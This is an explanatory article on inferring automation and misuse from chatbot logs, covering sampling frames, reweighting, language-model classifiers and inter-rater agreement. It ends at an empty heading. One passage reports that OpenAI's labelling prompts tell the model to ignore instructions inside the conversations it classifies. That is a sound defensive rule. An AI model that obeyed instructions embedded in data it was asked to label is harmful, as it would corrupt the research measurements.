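# Inferring automation and misuse from chatbot conversation logs

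## What chatbot logs contain and what is inferred from them

A conversation log is the stored record of a person's exchanges with an AI system, along with the time, account and product used. At the largest AI companies, these logs cover hundreds of millions of people. Since 2024, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Google have each used language models to sort large samples of these conversations by subject and purpose, and have published the totals.

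Readers of those totals mostly want to know how much work AI is taking over or how much people abuse the systems, for anything from spam to cyberattacks. If many conversations consist of people asking for replies to customers, then AI is doing some of the job of answering customers, and employers may need fewer people to do it. If a certain number of conversations look like attempts to write phishing emails, then fraudsters are presumably using the product on about that scale. Both are inferences, because the log holds only the exchange and some data about the account, and any job loss or fraud happens elsewhere. Fraudsters also have a strong reason to make their requests look innocent, whereas a shopkeeper answering customers has no reason to hide that she is working.

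### What a provider stores

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists what the company collects from an ordinary ChatGPT user, including prompts, uploaded files, images and audio, and account details such as name, date of birth and payment history. OpenAI also records the IP address, browser, device and time of each request, and estimates a rough location from the IP address. The list does not include occupation, so anyone who wants to know it has to infer it from the text. OpenAI stores a chat until the user deletes it, then removes it within 30 days unless it has a safety or legal reason to keep it or has already de-identified it for training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30 days for deleted chats with Claude, though Anthropic may keep de-identified copies for up to five years if the user allows training on them.

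A coding agent is a program that reads and edits a user's files and runs commands on the user's behalf. It leaves records in two places. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, runs on the user's machine but sends all prompts and model outputs to the company, as Anthropic explains in *Data usage*. It also keeps a plain-text transcript on the user's disk for 30 days by default, and it separately reports operational measurements that contain no code or file paths.

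The third common route (providers call each route a "surface") is the API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model without a chat window. The account belongs to the software's developer, and the provider may know nothing about the person using the software. OpenAI's *Your data* describes "abuse monitoring logs" that can contain prompts, responses and the outputs of OpenAI's classifiers, and that OpenAI keeps for up to 30 days by default. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs under a zero data retention contract.

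Anthropic gives different retention rules for its API in different documents. In *How long do you store my organization's data?* the company promises to delete inputs and outputs within 30 days. In *API and data retention* it states that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for some models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which require 30 days of storage. A researcher would have to ask which rule applied to the traffic in the sample. When Anthropic's safety systems flag a conversation, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. After six months, much of the ordinary API traffic that remains is therefore traffic the safety systems flagged, so a study of old API logs would find far more apparent abuse than there had been.

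### Why outsiders see so little of it

Axios wrote in *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* that "only AI providers have a direct view" of what people do with chatbots. The administrator of a company's ChatGPT account can also open employees' chats, and a court can demand records, but neither kind of access helps a researcher learn how people in general use chatbots.

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Anthropic, gives four reasons why providers themselves find the data hard to study and share. Users put private and commercial secrets into their chats. Paying people to read the chats raises ethical problems, since the work is repetitive and some of the material is distressing. Competitors can learn about a company's customers from usage figures. There are also millions of messages a day, too many for any human team to read. Language models have largely solved the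 last problem and eased the first two by reading the chats in place of people. The concern about competitors remains, so outsiders still get only what each company chooses to release.

Some researchers work around this by asking users to donate their conversations. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) studied donated chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It sorted them partly by OpenAI's published categories, because the only descriptions of use across all ChatGPT users are based on those categories. Outsiders who want to check a company's account of how its chatbot is used therefore start with the company's own categories.

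### One complaint, followed from the log to a conclusion

Suppose the owner of a small furniture shop pastes a customer's angry email about a cracked table into a chatbot and asks for a polite reply that offers half the money back. The model drafts one. She asks for a shorter version, copies it and closes the window. Analysts who study such conversations draw a sample, label each conversation, group similar ones, match the groups to a list of occupational tasks, publish totals, and then draw a conclusion about the economy. Some studies skip or reorder steps, but errors can occur at any of them.

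The shop owner's conversations enter the sample only if she used a product that the study covers. Tamkin and colleagues left business and API customers out of their published results. OpenAI excludes enterprise accounts and its coding agent, Codex, from its usage series, *Signals individual data* (2026), and warns that the series probably underrepresents business use as a result. Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026), in *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, had no access to the content of paid API requests. A larger retailer might connect its complaints inbox to a model through the API, so that replies go out without any employee seeing them. That use is more fully automated than the shop owner's, but more likely to be missing from the sample.

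A classifier then assigns each conversation to one of a fixed set of categories. In this field, the classifier is usually a language model following written instructions. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), which draws on a public collection of chats, the model is instructed to output 1 if the user's last message is likely part of some job and 0 if not. The instructions include "Rewrite this HR complaint" as the example of work and "does ice reduce pimples?" as the example of non-work. The shop owner's request would presumably get a 1. Her customer's request to sharpen the original complaint might also get a 1, since it shares most of the same words, even though it has nothing to do with anyone's job. Labeling work correctly matters a lot because only 14% of the conversational use in Google's data was related to work.

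A classifier that looks for abuse might wrongly flag a conversation because it contains a customer's name and address. In *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, Anthropic reported that its safety classifiers had sometimes flagged job seekers asking for help with their own résumés, because a résumé contains personal information.

The analysts then reduce her conversation to a short summary, such as "draft a reply to a customer complaint", and place it in a cluster, a group of conversations with similar summaries. If the cluster is too broad, it mixes people who answer complaints with people who write them, and every later step treats the mixture as one activity. Google's researchers discard any cluster with fewer than ten users, which protects those users but also removes unusual activities from the analysis.

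Most of these studies use O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks, to match conversations to occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used a version with 1,016 occupations and 19,265 tasks. Answering a complaint could be the job of a customer service representative, a retail manager or an online merchant, and the log does not record which of these the user is. Occupations also overlap within the database itself. Eloundou and colleagues point out that executing sales or other financial transactions is listed both for casino cashiers, who do it in person, and for online merchants, who do it entirely on a computer.

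Her conversation adds one to a total, which the company usually publishes as a share of all conversations. If people start chatting with the model twice as much about their hobbies, the share of complaint replies falls, even if shops use AI to answer as many complaints as before. A published share can also differ from prevalence, the true share of conversations that belong to a category. The two match only if the classifier wrongly includes as many conversations as it wrongly leaves out. For a rare category such as fraud, wrongly flagging even a small fraction of the innocent conversations can produce more false cases than there are real ones.

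Suppose all of that went right, and an analyst concludes that AI has automated part of the work of answering complaints. The conclusion may still lack construct validity, meaning that the measure may not capture the thing it is named after. The analyst can see from the log that the model produced a reply, but not whether the owner sent it, whether it saved her time, or whether she would otherwise have paid an assistant to write one or ignored the email. Iscenko and colleagues accept this limit and describe their data as a record of behaviour that does not measure productivity.

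Inferring misuse has the same weakness. If the user were someone posing as the shop owner who planned to add a link that collects card numbers, the text in the log could be identical. Misuse can also be impossible to see in any single conversation. In September 2024 Anthropic found a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the pattern across accounts did.

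### From what AI could do to what people do with it

Before companies published anything from their logs, economists estimated AI's reach from job descriptions. The result is theoretical exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could in principle do or speed up. Eloundou and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, set the bar at halving the time a task takes without any loss of quality. A task that ChatGPT alone could speed up that much they labelled E1. If it would take additional software built on top of the model, they labelled it E2, and everything else E0. They then scored each occupation in three ways:

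- α = share of E1 tasks
- β = share of E1 tasks + half the share of E2 tasks
- ζ = share of E1 tasks + share of E2 tasks

An occupation with ten equally important tasks, two of them E1 and four E2, has an α of 0.2, a β of 0.4 and a ζ of 0.6. In their occupation averages, the researchers gave core tasks twice the weight of supplemental ones. Across all occupations, the human raters' averages were 0.14, 0.30 and 0.46, so estimated exposure more than triples depending on how much weight one gives to software that mostly did not exist yet. The paper's best-known figure, that around 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, uses β.

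There is some reason to doubt the labels, which came from the researchers, from annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and from GPT-4, rather than from people who do the jobs. GPT-4 and the humans agreed on the E1 label 80.8% of the time. But each gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so two raters assigning it at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of E1 labels was just 0.223, compared with 0.591 for β and 0.654 for ζ, which are broader scores. Percentage agreement makes any classifier look better than it is when one category is much larger than the rest, and the studies of chat logs have the same problem.

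Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that exposure does not separate tasks where AI would help a worker from tasks where it would replace one, and that it assumes a job is little more than the sum of its listed tasks. *AI and jobs*, a review of this literature by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), adds that such measures capture whether automating a task is feasible but leave out the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how fast anyone does it.

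With usage logs, researchers could see what people had actually tried. The first large sources were the public collections LMSYS-Chat-1M, released in 2023, and WildChat, released in 2024. Both are skewed. Tamkin and colleagues compared them with traffic on Claude's website and found that WildChat held many requests for image-generation prompts, while LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations in which people were testing the model. In December 2024 Anthropic announced Clio, a system for summarising and grouping conversations without people reading them, and applied it to a million chats. Its Economic Index followed in February 2025. According to Axios, the Index started from around a million conversations over seven days, kept only those about work, and came with data that outside researchers could download.

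Later that year, Microsoft researchers published a study of conversations with the company's Copilot chatbot. OpenAI's economists and David Deming of Harvard then analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. In *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI called this the most comprehensive study of consumer use to date. OpenAI has since turned the work into a regularly updated series, which by October 2026 covered July 2024 to September 2026. Google followed in July 2026 with ATLAS, the largest of these samples. It contains 14,653,926 interactions from two weeks in April, drawn from Google's Gemini app, its AI search mode and the unpaid part of its API.

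## Drawing the sample

Google's sample of 14.7 million interactions is large enough that chance should add little error. Even with 100,000 independent conversations, a share of 14% would have a standard error of about a tenth of a percentage point. But a larger sample doesn't correct for missing conversations that the researchers had no way of drawing. The set of records they can draw from is called the sampling frame, and the frames of the published studies differ so much that their headline figures often describe different people doing different things.

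### Provider and product

The share of conversations about coding varies widely by provider. Anthropic (2026), in the March edition of its Economic Index, matched 35% of conversations on its consumer website, Claude.ai, to computer and mathematical occupations, with coding the most common use. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, examined files that OpenAI released in October 2026 and reported that programming, mathematics and data analysis together made up only 4.6% of ChatGPT requests that September.

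The two figures measure slightly different things, since Anthropic sorts conversations by occupation and OpenAI sorts single messages by topic. The samples were also taken seven months apart. These differences probably explain little of the gap. ChatGPT's share was only 13.5% even at the start of OpenAI's series in July 2024, and if coding chats run longer than others, counting messages rather than conversations should have raised that share.

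Claude's users are also a small part of the public. Epoch AI, a research organisation, surveyed US adults three times in March and April 2026 with the pollster Ipsos, and found that between 3.0% and 4.4% had used Claude in the past week. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports that 50% had used an AI service, so fewer than one in ten of those people had used Claude. An analyst who treated Claude's logs as representative of AI use across the whole economy would greatly overestimate the share of AI use that is programming.

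The share of use that is for work varies just as widely. Work accounted for 14% of use in Google's data and 32% of ChatGPT requests in September 2026. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 82% to 89% for Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant built into office software. *Understanding the AI economy* (Iscenko and Strand, 2026) lists Workspace, Google's office software, among the products missing from ATLAS, along with Google Translate and agentic coding tools. Google's figure would presumably be higher if it included Workspace.

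People also use the same company's models differently in different products. In a later 2026 edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic compared blog posts and articles written with Claude Code to those written in its chat app or in Cowork, its agent for general office work. The median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt, while the median chat or Cowork conversation took 13 exchanges. A study of chat alone would therefore have found much less delegation.

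Users can also move from a product that a study covers to one it doesn't. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computer and mathematical tasks fell by 18% on Claude.ai and rose by 14% in Anthropic's API traffic, which includes Claude Code. Anyone with only the website's data might have concluded that programmers were losing interest. Some of the fall in ChatGPT's coding share could likewise be due to users moving to Codex, which the series does not cover.

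Anthropic draws its API sample from "first-party" traffic, meaning requests sent directly to the company. The API figures therefore exclude requests that businesses make to Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services.

### Which accounts drop out

Companies exclude some of a product's users before they sample. The first version of OpenAI's Signals series covers only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, according to the documentation OpenAI published with it. Version 3.0 also excludes users who have deleted their accounts or refused to let OpenAI train on their data, according to documentation that Rijo quotes. OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT left out people who used the product without logging in, as the United Nations University (UNU) points out in a summary.

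Leaving out minors presumably removes a lot of homework. The effect of leaving out people who refuse to let their chats be used for training is harder to guess. A lawyer who pastes a client's contract into a chat has more reason to refuse than someone planning a holiday, so the remaining messages may underrepresent confidential work.

Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, which took effect in 2025, chats are kept for five years if the user allows training on them and for 30 days otherwise. A sample of year-old chats would therefore probably come mostly from users who agreed to training. Some customers have zero data retention, so researchers can't sample their text at all, and misuse is harder to find.

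Counts and colleagues excluded educational institutions and all data that Microsoft must keep inside the EU, so their "global" sample is missing much European office work. They also studied only the chat window, which leaves out uses such as pressing a button in Outlook to summarise an email thread. To compare industries, they picked between five and eleven companies each in banking, manufacturing and consulting. All had used Copilot heavily over a sustained period, so the results for each industry describe only a few heavy users.

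The table below lists the sampling frames of the main studies. The size of Anthropic's November 2025 sample comes from *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), an outside summary of the report Anthropic (2026) published in January.

| Study | Products covered | Dates | Size | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, January 2026 | Claude.ai, first-party API | November 2025 | About 1 million conversations and 1 million API transcripts | API use through other companies' clouds |
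| Anthropic, March 2026 | Claude.ai, first-party API | 5–12 February 2026 | 1 million conversations | API use through other companies' clouds |
| Anthropic, later in 2026 | Chat, Cowork, Claude Code, first-party API | Spring 2026 | A slice of every day's conversations | API use through other companies' clouds |
| OpenAI, 2025 | ChatGPT consumer plans | Mainly May 2024 – June 2025 | 1.5 million conversations | Business and education accounts, under-18s, logged-out users |
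| OpenAI, Signals 3.0 | ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus, Pro | July 2024 – September 2026 | 1 million messages a month | Enterprise accounts, Codex, under-18s, deleted accounts, training opt-outs |
| Counts and colleagues, user intent | Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat | 16–22 February 2026 | 175,274 prompts | EU-restricted data, educational institutions, use inside documents and email |
| Counts and colleagues, trends in intent | Same | 1 June – 22 September 2025 | 5,342,156 prompts | Same |
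| Counts and colleagues, work activities | Same | 14–21 February 2026 | 105,000 conversations | Same |
| Iscenko and colleagues | Gemini app, AI Mode, unpaid Gemini API | 6–19 April 2026 | 14,653,926 interactions | Paid API content, Workspace, Translate, AI Overviews, coding agent |

Microsoft's earlier study of its general Copilot chatbot is smaller, with about 200,000 conversations, according to *Where can AI be used?* (2026). OpenAI's series began with 100,000 messages a month. It now has a million a month for 27 months, which makes it larger than ATLAS.

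### Choosing the dates

Until March 2026, each edition of the Economic Index used seven days of traffic. Anthropic now samples some conversations every day. The daily data show that personal use rises from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A seven-day sample also includes a weekend, so its average can still be right, but it can't show whether that weekend was typical.

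Short events distort samples more. US tax returns were due on 15 April 2026, and on the day before, tax conversations were eight times as common on Claude as on the average day in May. They were about as common on the 15th and dropped sharply on the 16th. A seven-day sample from early April would have missed almost all of this spike, and one from the middle of the month would have made tax help look like a major use of AI.

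Google's two-week sample included the US tax filing deadline. Iscenko and colleagues found that government services and civic obligations were overrepresented almost twentyfold relative to the time people spend on them. Americans rushing to file their taxes may account for some of that, but two weeks of data cannot show how much. Microsoft's week in February 2026 contained the Lunar New Year and a US public holiday, which makes it an odd choice for measuring office work.

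Comparing two short samples is riskier still, because seasonal changes can look like trends. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026. Anthropic attributes part of the drop to students being on winter break. But more casual users were also signing up in February, and a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, came out during the sample week. Once daily sampling has run for more than a year, researchers can compare one February with the next and remove at least the regular seasonal changes.

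### Deciding what to count

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Ninety are light users with one conversation each, and 10% of those conversations are about coding. The other ten are heavy users with fifty conversations each, and 80% of those conversations are about coding. In a random sample of all conversations, about 69% would be about coding on average, but in a sample of one random conversation per user, only 17% would be.

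- Counting each conversation once: (9 + 400) ÷ (90 + 500) = 409 ÷ 590, or about 69%.
- Counting each user equally: (90 × 10% + 10 × 80%) ÷ 100 = 17%.

Both answers are correct. The first describes what the company's product is mostly used for, and the second describes how its average user divides their use. The second is more useful to an economist who wants to know how many workers AI might affect, though that economist might prefer the share of users who coded at least once. That share is 19% if all ten heavy users coded at some point.

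A researcher can also limit how much any one person contributes. When Anthropic linked a survey of its users to their logs, it sampled at most 20 sessions per person and dropped anyone with fewer than five. In the example, the 20-session limit alone would lower coding's share from 69% to 58%. Adding the five-session minimum would remove all ninety light users and raise the share to 80%. Anthropic reasonably wanted to avoid judging people on one or two sessions, but the results describe regular users.

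OpenAI samples messages, so a chat with twenty user messages is twenty times as likely to contribute to the sample as a chat with one. Counts and colleagues classified one randomly chosen prompt per conversation, which gives long and short chats equal weight. They compared their results with OpenAI's and found, for instance, that people use Copilot more than ChatGPT for decision making and problem solving. Some of that difference could come from how the two companies sampled their data.

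Agents make the problem worse. Claude Code splits a programming job into many smaller API calls, and Anthropic labels each call as a separate task in its API data. The same work could appear as one session in one dataset and as dozens of tasks in another.

Another option is to count tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, those about building apps use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. A conversation about building an app therefore counts as much as at least fifteen explanations. Token counts measure computing costs well, but they are a poor measure of how many people use a technology. Companies can count users directly instead, as OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* does with adults who were active in the seven days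 before the start of each month.

### Public collections of chats

Researchers without access to a company's logs can use WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, but the way these were collected shaped their contents. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot in return for letting researchers publish their conversations. Much of LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a website where visitors compare models, which helps explain why Tamkin and colleagues found that so many of its users were testing the model. Few people would paste their employer's secrets into either service. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes public datasets as skewed towards more casual use. Anthropic has an interest in presenting its own data as better, but one would expect this skew given how the datasets were collected.

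The skew can also spread to studies of other data. Counts and colleagues built the categories for their study of office work by running an automated procedure on WildChat, which records volunteers' conversations with a free chatbot, and merging the results with categories that Microsoft's product managers had chosen. Without the managers' categories, they would have sorted office work only by what those volunteers did.

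In 2026 Anthropic tried an alternative, collecting data for studies designed by three outside research groups. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), one of these studies, covers 249,834 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. This avoids relying on volunteers, but the sample comes only from the Free, Pro and Max plans, so business customers are still missing.

### Finding out who is absent

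Half of US adults had not used an AI service in the past week, so they do not appear in that week's logs. A population poll can reach them because it starts from a list of people. For Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), Ipsos surveyed 2,015 US adults in October from a panel it recruits by sampling home addresses. Epoch AI then weighted the answers to match the census.

Polls also show which workers are overrepresented in the logs. In a Gallup survey of more than 22,000 US workers, reported in The Independent's *Americans are embracing AI in the workplace at remarkable speed*, 12% used AI daily in their jobs, compared with about three in ten technology workers. In Anthropic's survey of its own users, roughly 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US jobs. Women were 12% of the respondents whose answers Anthropic linked to usage data. On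 ChatGPT, by contrast, users with typically feminine first names sent 51.8% of requests in September 2026, among users whose names OpenAI could classify.

Chatbot use also varies widely between countries. The OECD's *How people are using GenAI chatbots* uses estimates of web traffic to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across the countries studied, the share of the population visiting at least one of them rose from about 18% in January 2025 to 28% a year later. In Singapore it reached 63%. These figures leave out AI built into other software, and the estimates are less reliable for small countries.

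Unlike logs, polls can sample the whole population, but they contain little detail. If 4.4% of a poll's 2,015 respondents use Claude, that is about 90 people, far too few to say much about how accountants or nurses use it.

### What reweighting can repair

If a group is in the sample in the wrong proportion, and its true proportion is known, an analyst can correct the total:

corrected share of coding = sum over groups of (group's true share × share of coding within the group)

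Counts and colleagues sampled 15,000 conversations a day for a week to study work activities. Weekends therefore make up 29% of the sample, although offices are presumably much quieter then. If only 10% of all conversations took place on weekends, each weekend conversation should get a weight of 0.35 and each weekday conversation 1.26. OpenAI applies this kind of correction to its own series because changes in its logging systems altered how many messages it sampled on different days. Its weights never exceed 1.5, and it describes their effect as minor.

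Larger corrections come at a cost, which analysts express as the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative:

effective size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

In the coding example, counting users equally means giving each light user's conversation a weight of 1 and each heavy user's a weight of 1/50. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 90.2, so the 590 conversations have an effective sample size of only about 111 (100²/90.2). A company with millions of conversations would still have plenty of data, but a researcher studying one occupation in one country may not.

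Reweighting can't correct for a group that is missing altogether, because the sample contains no data from that group to weight. Suppose the enterprise accounts and Codex sessions that OpenAI leaves out made up a fifth of all use. Coding is 4.6% of the other four fifths, so its overall share could be anywhere from 3.7%, if none of the missing use were coding, to 23.7%, if all of it were. Only data from the missing fifth, not more consumer messages, could narrow that range.

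The same applies, less visibly, to people who refuse to let their conversations be used for training. An analyst could weight the remaining users to match the age and nationality of all users, but this would work only if people who refuse use the chatbot in the same way as people of the same age and nationality who accept. The analyst cannot check this from the sample, because it contains no logs from people who refused.

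Users who have quit are missing too. Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier had more successful conversations than newer users, as judged by Claude. The difference was about 5 percentage points, or about 4 after adjusting for the task, model, country and other factors. People may get better with practice, or those who got poor results may have left. Anthropic acknowledges that the data exclude people who signed up a year ago and have since stopped using Claude, so the remaining long-term users could look more skilled even if nobody had learned anything. Following the same accounts from their first day would help separate the two explanations.

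## Labelling conversations with a language model

Software sends each sampled message to the language model with the analysts' written instructions and stores the answer, usually a single word or number. Labelling a million messages takes little more human effort than labelling a thousand, and analysts can change a category by editing a few sentences. But which messages a study counts as "work" depends on how the model interprets those sentences.

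### OpenAI's classifiers

The best-documented case is OpenAI's 2025 study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji, Thomas Cunningham and colleagues. They used GPT-5 to label messages in several ways, including how satisfied the user seemed. OpenAI reprinted four of the prompts with its Signals series:

- **Work:** is the user's last message likely to be part of a job, yes or no?
- **Intent:** is the user Asking (seeking information or advice), Doing (requesting output that the model mostly creates) or Expressing (neither of these)?
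- **Topic:** which of 24 labels fits best? OpenAI merges these into seven groups.
- **Work activity:** which of 332 activities in O\*NET is the user trying to carry out?

In the first two prompts, OpenAI also tells the model not to follow any instructions in the conversation. Otherwise, if a message asked for a translation, the model might provide one instead of labelling the message.

Some of the headline results depend on how OpenAI merges the topics. It counts translation as writing, for example, and translation made up about a sixth of all "writing" messages in the 2025 study. It files recipes under seeking information but fitness advice under practical guidance.

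The researchers also had to choose how much text to label at once. A single message such as "shorter, please" means little by itself, but a whole conversation can cover many topics because some people keep one chat going indefinitely. The researchers labelled single messages and let the model read up to ten earlier ones as context. This doesn't always help. In a test described in a commentary on the Thoughtful Technologist blog, the model was given the work prompt and an invented conversation that was about work until a casual final message, and it answered 0, meaning not work. That may be the right label for the message, but someone who chats politely with ChatGPT while working will appear to use it less for work than someone who doesn't.

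OpenAI's researchers did not give the model the user's occupation or education, although this would probably have improved its labels. In *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, Daepp and Slaughter (2026) sorted Microsoft Copilot conversations from 2024 into schooling, paid work, household tasks, personal care and leisure. To give the model context about each user, they first had it summarise all of that user's sampled conversations, then label each one using the summary. This substantially improved the labels. For example, an algebra problem could come from a pupil or a teacher, and the user's other conversations may show which. But one wrong summary can make every label for that user wrong.

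### Checking the labels against people

To validate a classifier, researchers have people label some of the same conversations and compare the answers. Since percentage agreement looks high whenever one category dominates, they usually report Cohen's kappa (κ), or Fleiss' kappa for three or more raters:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

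A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two raters who each label 14% of messages as work and agree on 90% of all messages get a κ of only 0.58, because they would agree on 76% by chance.

OpenAI's researchers did not read users' messages, so they checked their labelling prompts on conversations from WildChat. According to the Thoughtful Technologist commentary, they used only 149 conversations, and the human labellers often disagreed with each other. Agreement between labellers (κ) was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for interaction quality. Because 0.13 is so close to chance, the quality labels are weak evidence of whether users are satisfied.

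The classifiers may also make different mistakes on WildChat than on ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* applied the same prompts to the Australian part of WildChat and classified most interactions as Doing and most conversations as work, whereas OpenAI found that Asking was the most common intent and that most messages were unrelated to work. Australians may use chatbots differently, but WildChat's unusual users probably explain part of the difference.

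In the 2026 study of donated chats, which shares its title with OpenAI's, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella checked the model's labels on real ChatGPT histories that they had permission to read. One of them labelled 194 conversations without seeing the model's answers. Agreement with the model on intent was κ = 0.55. The model was fairly accurate on Asking and Doing, but only 35% of the conversations it labelled Expressing belonged in that category. It found 78% of those that did belong, so it reported about 2.2 times as many as there were (0.78 ÷ 0.35).

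This was not an exact test of OpenAI's prompt, because Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had redefined Expressing as sharing emotions, statements or reflections, and had added an "Other" category for whatever was left. OpenAI's version uses Expressing for anything that doesn't fit its other categories.

They also used a prompt from Anthropic to separate work, coursework and personal use, with a κ of 0.82. The most common mistake was labelling personal conversations as work, in 15 of the 194 cases. Work made up 21% of all the donated conversations. If the model labelled a similar share of the checked sample as work, more than a third of those conversations were really personal. The overall κ can therefore be good even when the results are poor for work, the category that matters most to an economist.

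### Where people disagree

People can agree closely when the question is simple and they know the context. In *When Less Is More* (2026), three annotators who could see information about the user's job labelled 1,000 queries from a workplace AI platform as clearly work-related, weakly work-related or personal. The annotators agreed with each other at κ = 0.87, and the model agreed with their majority label at κ = 0.82.

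Questions about how a person and a model work together are harder to label. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), three annotators judged whether messages were collaborative or directive, a distinction close to the one researchers draw between assistance and automation. The annotators agreed with each other at a κ of 0.51, while the classifier agreed with their consensus at only 0.27.

Whether a chatbot completed a task is even harder to label. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports 62% agreement (κ = 0.25) between its two authors, who each sorted WildChat conversations into completed, partially completed and not completed. The paper concludes that the language model's labels depended mostly on how concrete the task was, since a conversation that consists of "Hi" contains nothing to complete. The labels may therefore show what kind of task people bring rather than how well the chatbot does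 it.

A single person can be inconsistent too. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), a coder labelled the same 65 turns twice. Agreement between the two passes (κ) was at least 0.84 for most categories but only 0.40 for "Think Aloud", because the coder's threshold had shifted after a pause.

Disagreement between people limits how accurate a classifier can appear. Take a yes-or-no question on which two people agree 70% of the time. If the question has a right answer, the answers are evenly split, and both people make independent mistakes at the same rate, then each is right about 82% of the time:

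0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.70

A perfect classifier would therefore match either person only 82% of the time. It would match the majority of three such people about 91% of the time, so it helps to have several people label each conversation. But adding more people won't produce a right answer if they disagree because the question has none.

In *Why2Speak* (2026), two annotators and a classifier sorted 120 interventions in conversations into five types. One annotator used the label "synthesis or reframing" 16 times, the other 36 times, and the classifier 34 times. The classifier would therefore look much better if it were compared only with the second annotator. The researchers attribute the disagreement to the categories and argue that no automatic labeller can be more reliable than the scheme it applies.

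A model can still agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Daepp and Slaughter found that two human reviewers agreed on 69.8% of labels, while the model agreed with one of them on 73.8%. The model's agreement with the reviewers' consensus was κ = 0.74. Daepp and Slaughter take this as evidence that the remaining disagreements are ambiguous cases. That is plausible, but they had refined the prompt using labels that two researchers had agreed on, so the prompt may also have led the model to settle such cases the way the team does.

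Researchers still need human labels even if they compare several models. In *How Do I ...?* (2026), eleven language models and three people classified students' questions to a chatbot. On the same questions, the models agreed with each other more (κ = 0.53) than the people did (κ = 0.47), but the models' shared interpretations differed from the people's. Models trained on similar text may well make the same mistakes.

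### Questions that force an answer

Even a capable model will give bad labels if the question is bad. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (August 2026), guidance for the outside groups that had studied Claude's logs, warns that Claude will make any judgment it is asked for, even when the conversation contains almost no evidence for it. For example, if Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running, it might record someone who asks for book recommendations as disliking running, because reading is a stationary activity.

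The same thing happens, with worse consequences, when a researcher asks a model what went wrong in each conversation. If the model can't answer "nothing", it will report 1,000 problems in 1,000 conversations. Anthropic strongly advises against drawing conclusions about harm from answers to questions like this.

OpenAI's topic and work-activity prompts allow the model to answer that a message is unclear, but its work and intent prompts do not. A request to explain compound interest could come from a bank trainee or a pensioner, but the model must still label it 1 (work) or 0 (not work). If it tends to label ambiguous messages 0, the estimated share of work messages will be too low. An "unclear" option would at least show how many messages were ambiguous. If 30% of messages were clearly work and 15% were unclear, the true share would be between 30% and 45%, assuming the clear cases were labelled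 correctly.

Small differences in how users word a request can also change its label. The Thoughtful Technologist commentary reports that OpenAI's intent prompt classified a question about how an email "should look more professional" as Asking, although the user presumably wanted a better email. OpenAI's example of Doing is a request to rewrite an email more formally. If people start phrasing the same request more politely, the share of Doing could fall even though they want the same thing.

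A study's description of a category can also differ from the prompt it used. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* defines work-related requests as including academic and productivity-oriented ones, but the model was only asked about "work/employment". A reader might assume that students' essays count as work, but the model wasn't told to include them.

Researchers usually find such problems by reading conversations and revising the question. Anthropic says its teams revise their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude's logs because every new set of results needed a privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could read the chats. Some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, which is less casual and less creative. Anthropic removed one question from the University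 of Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

Anthropic recommends adding a "nothing notable" option to any question that must be answered for every conversation. Researchers can also run a separate classifier first and ask the detailed question only about the conversations it flags. The classifier makes errors too, and any conversation it misses is left out of the second step. To measure how common something is, Anthropic prefers fixed categories to open-ended clusters, whose sizes can change from one run to the next.

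Neither remedy shows whether the answers are right, so people still need to check a sample, preferably from the traffic the study describes. They can do this without exposing users' identities. Daepp and Slaughter validated their classifier on 756 Copilot conversations from which privacy filters had removed names, addresses and contact details.

The sample should also contain enough of the rarer labels. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* drew equal numbers of conversations from each of the model's three labels. On that sample, the model matched one author 52% of the time and the other 39%. Reweighting the results to the real mix of labels raised these figures to 72% and 81%, respectively. Since the classifier was the same in both cases, an accuracy figure means little unless the researchers also explain how they chose the sample.

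### Correcting the total

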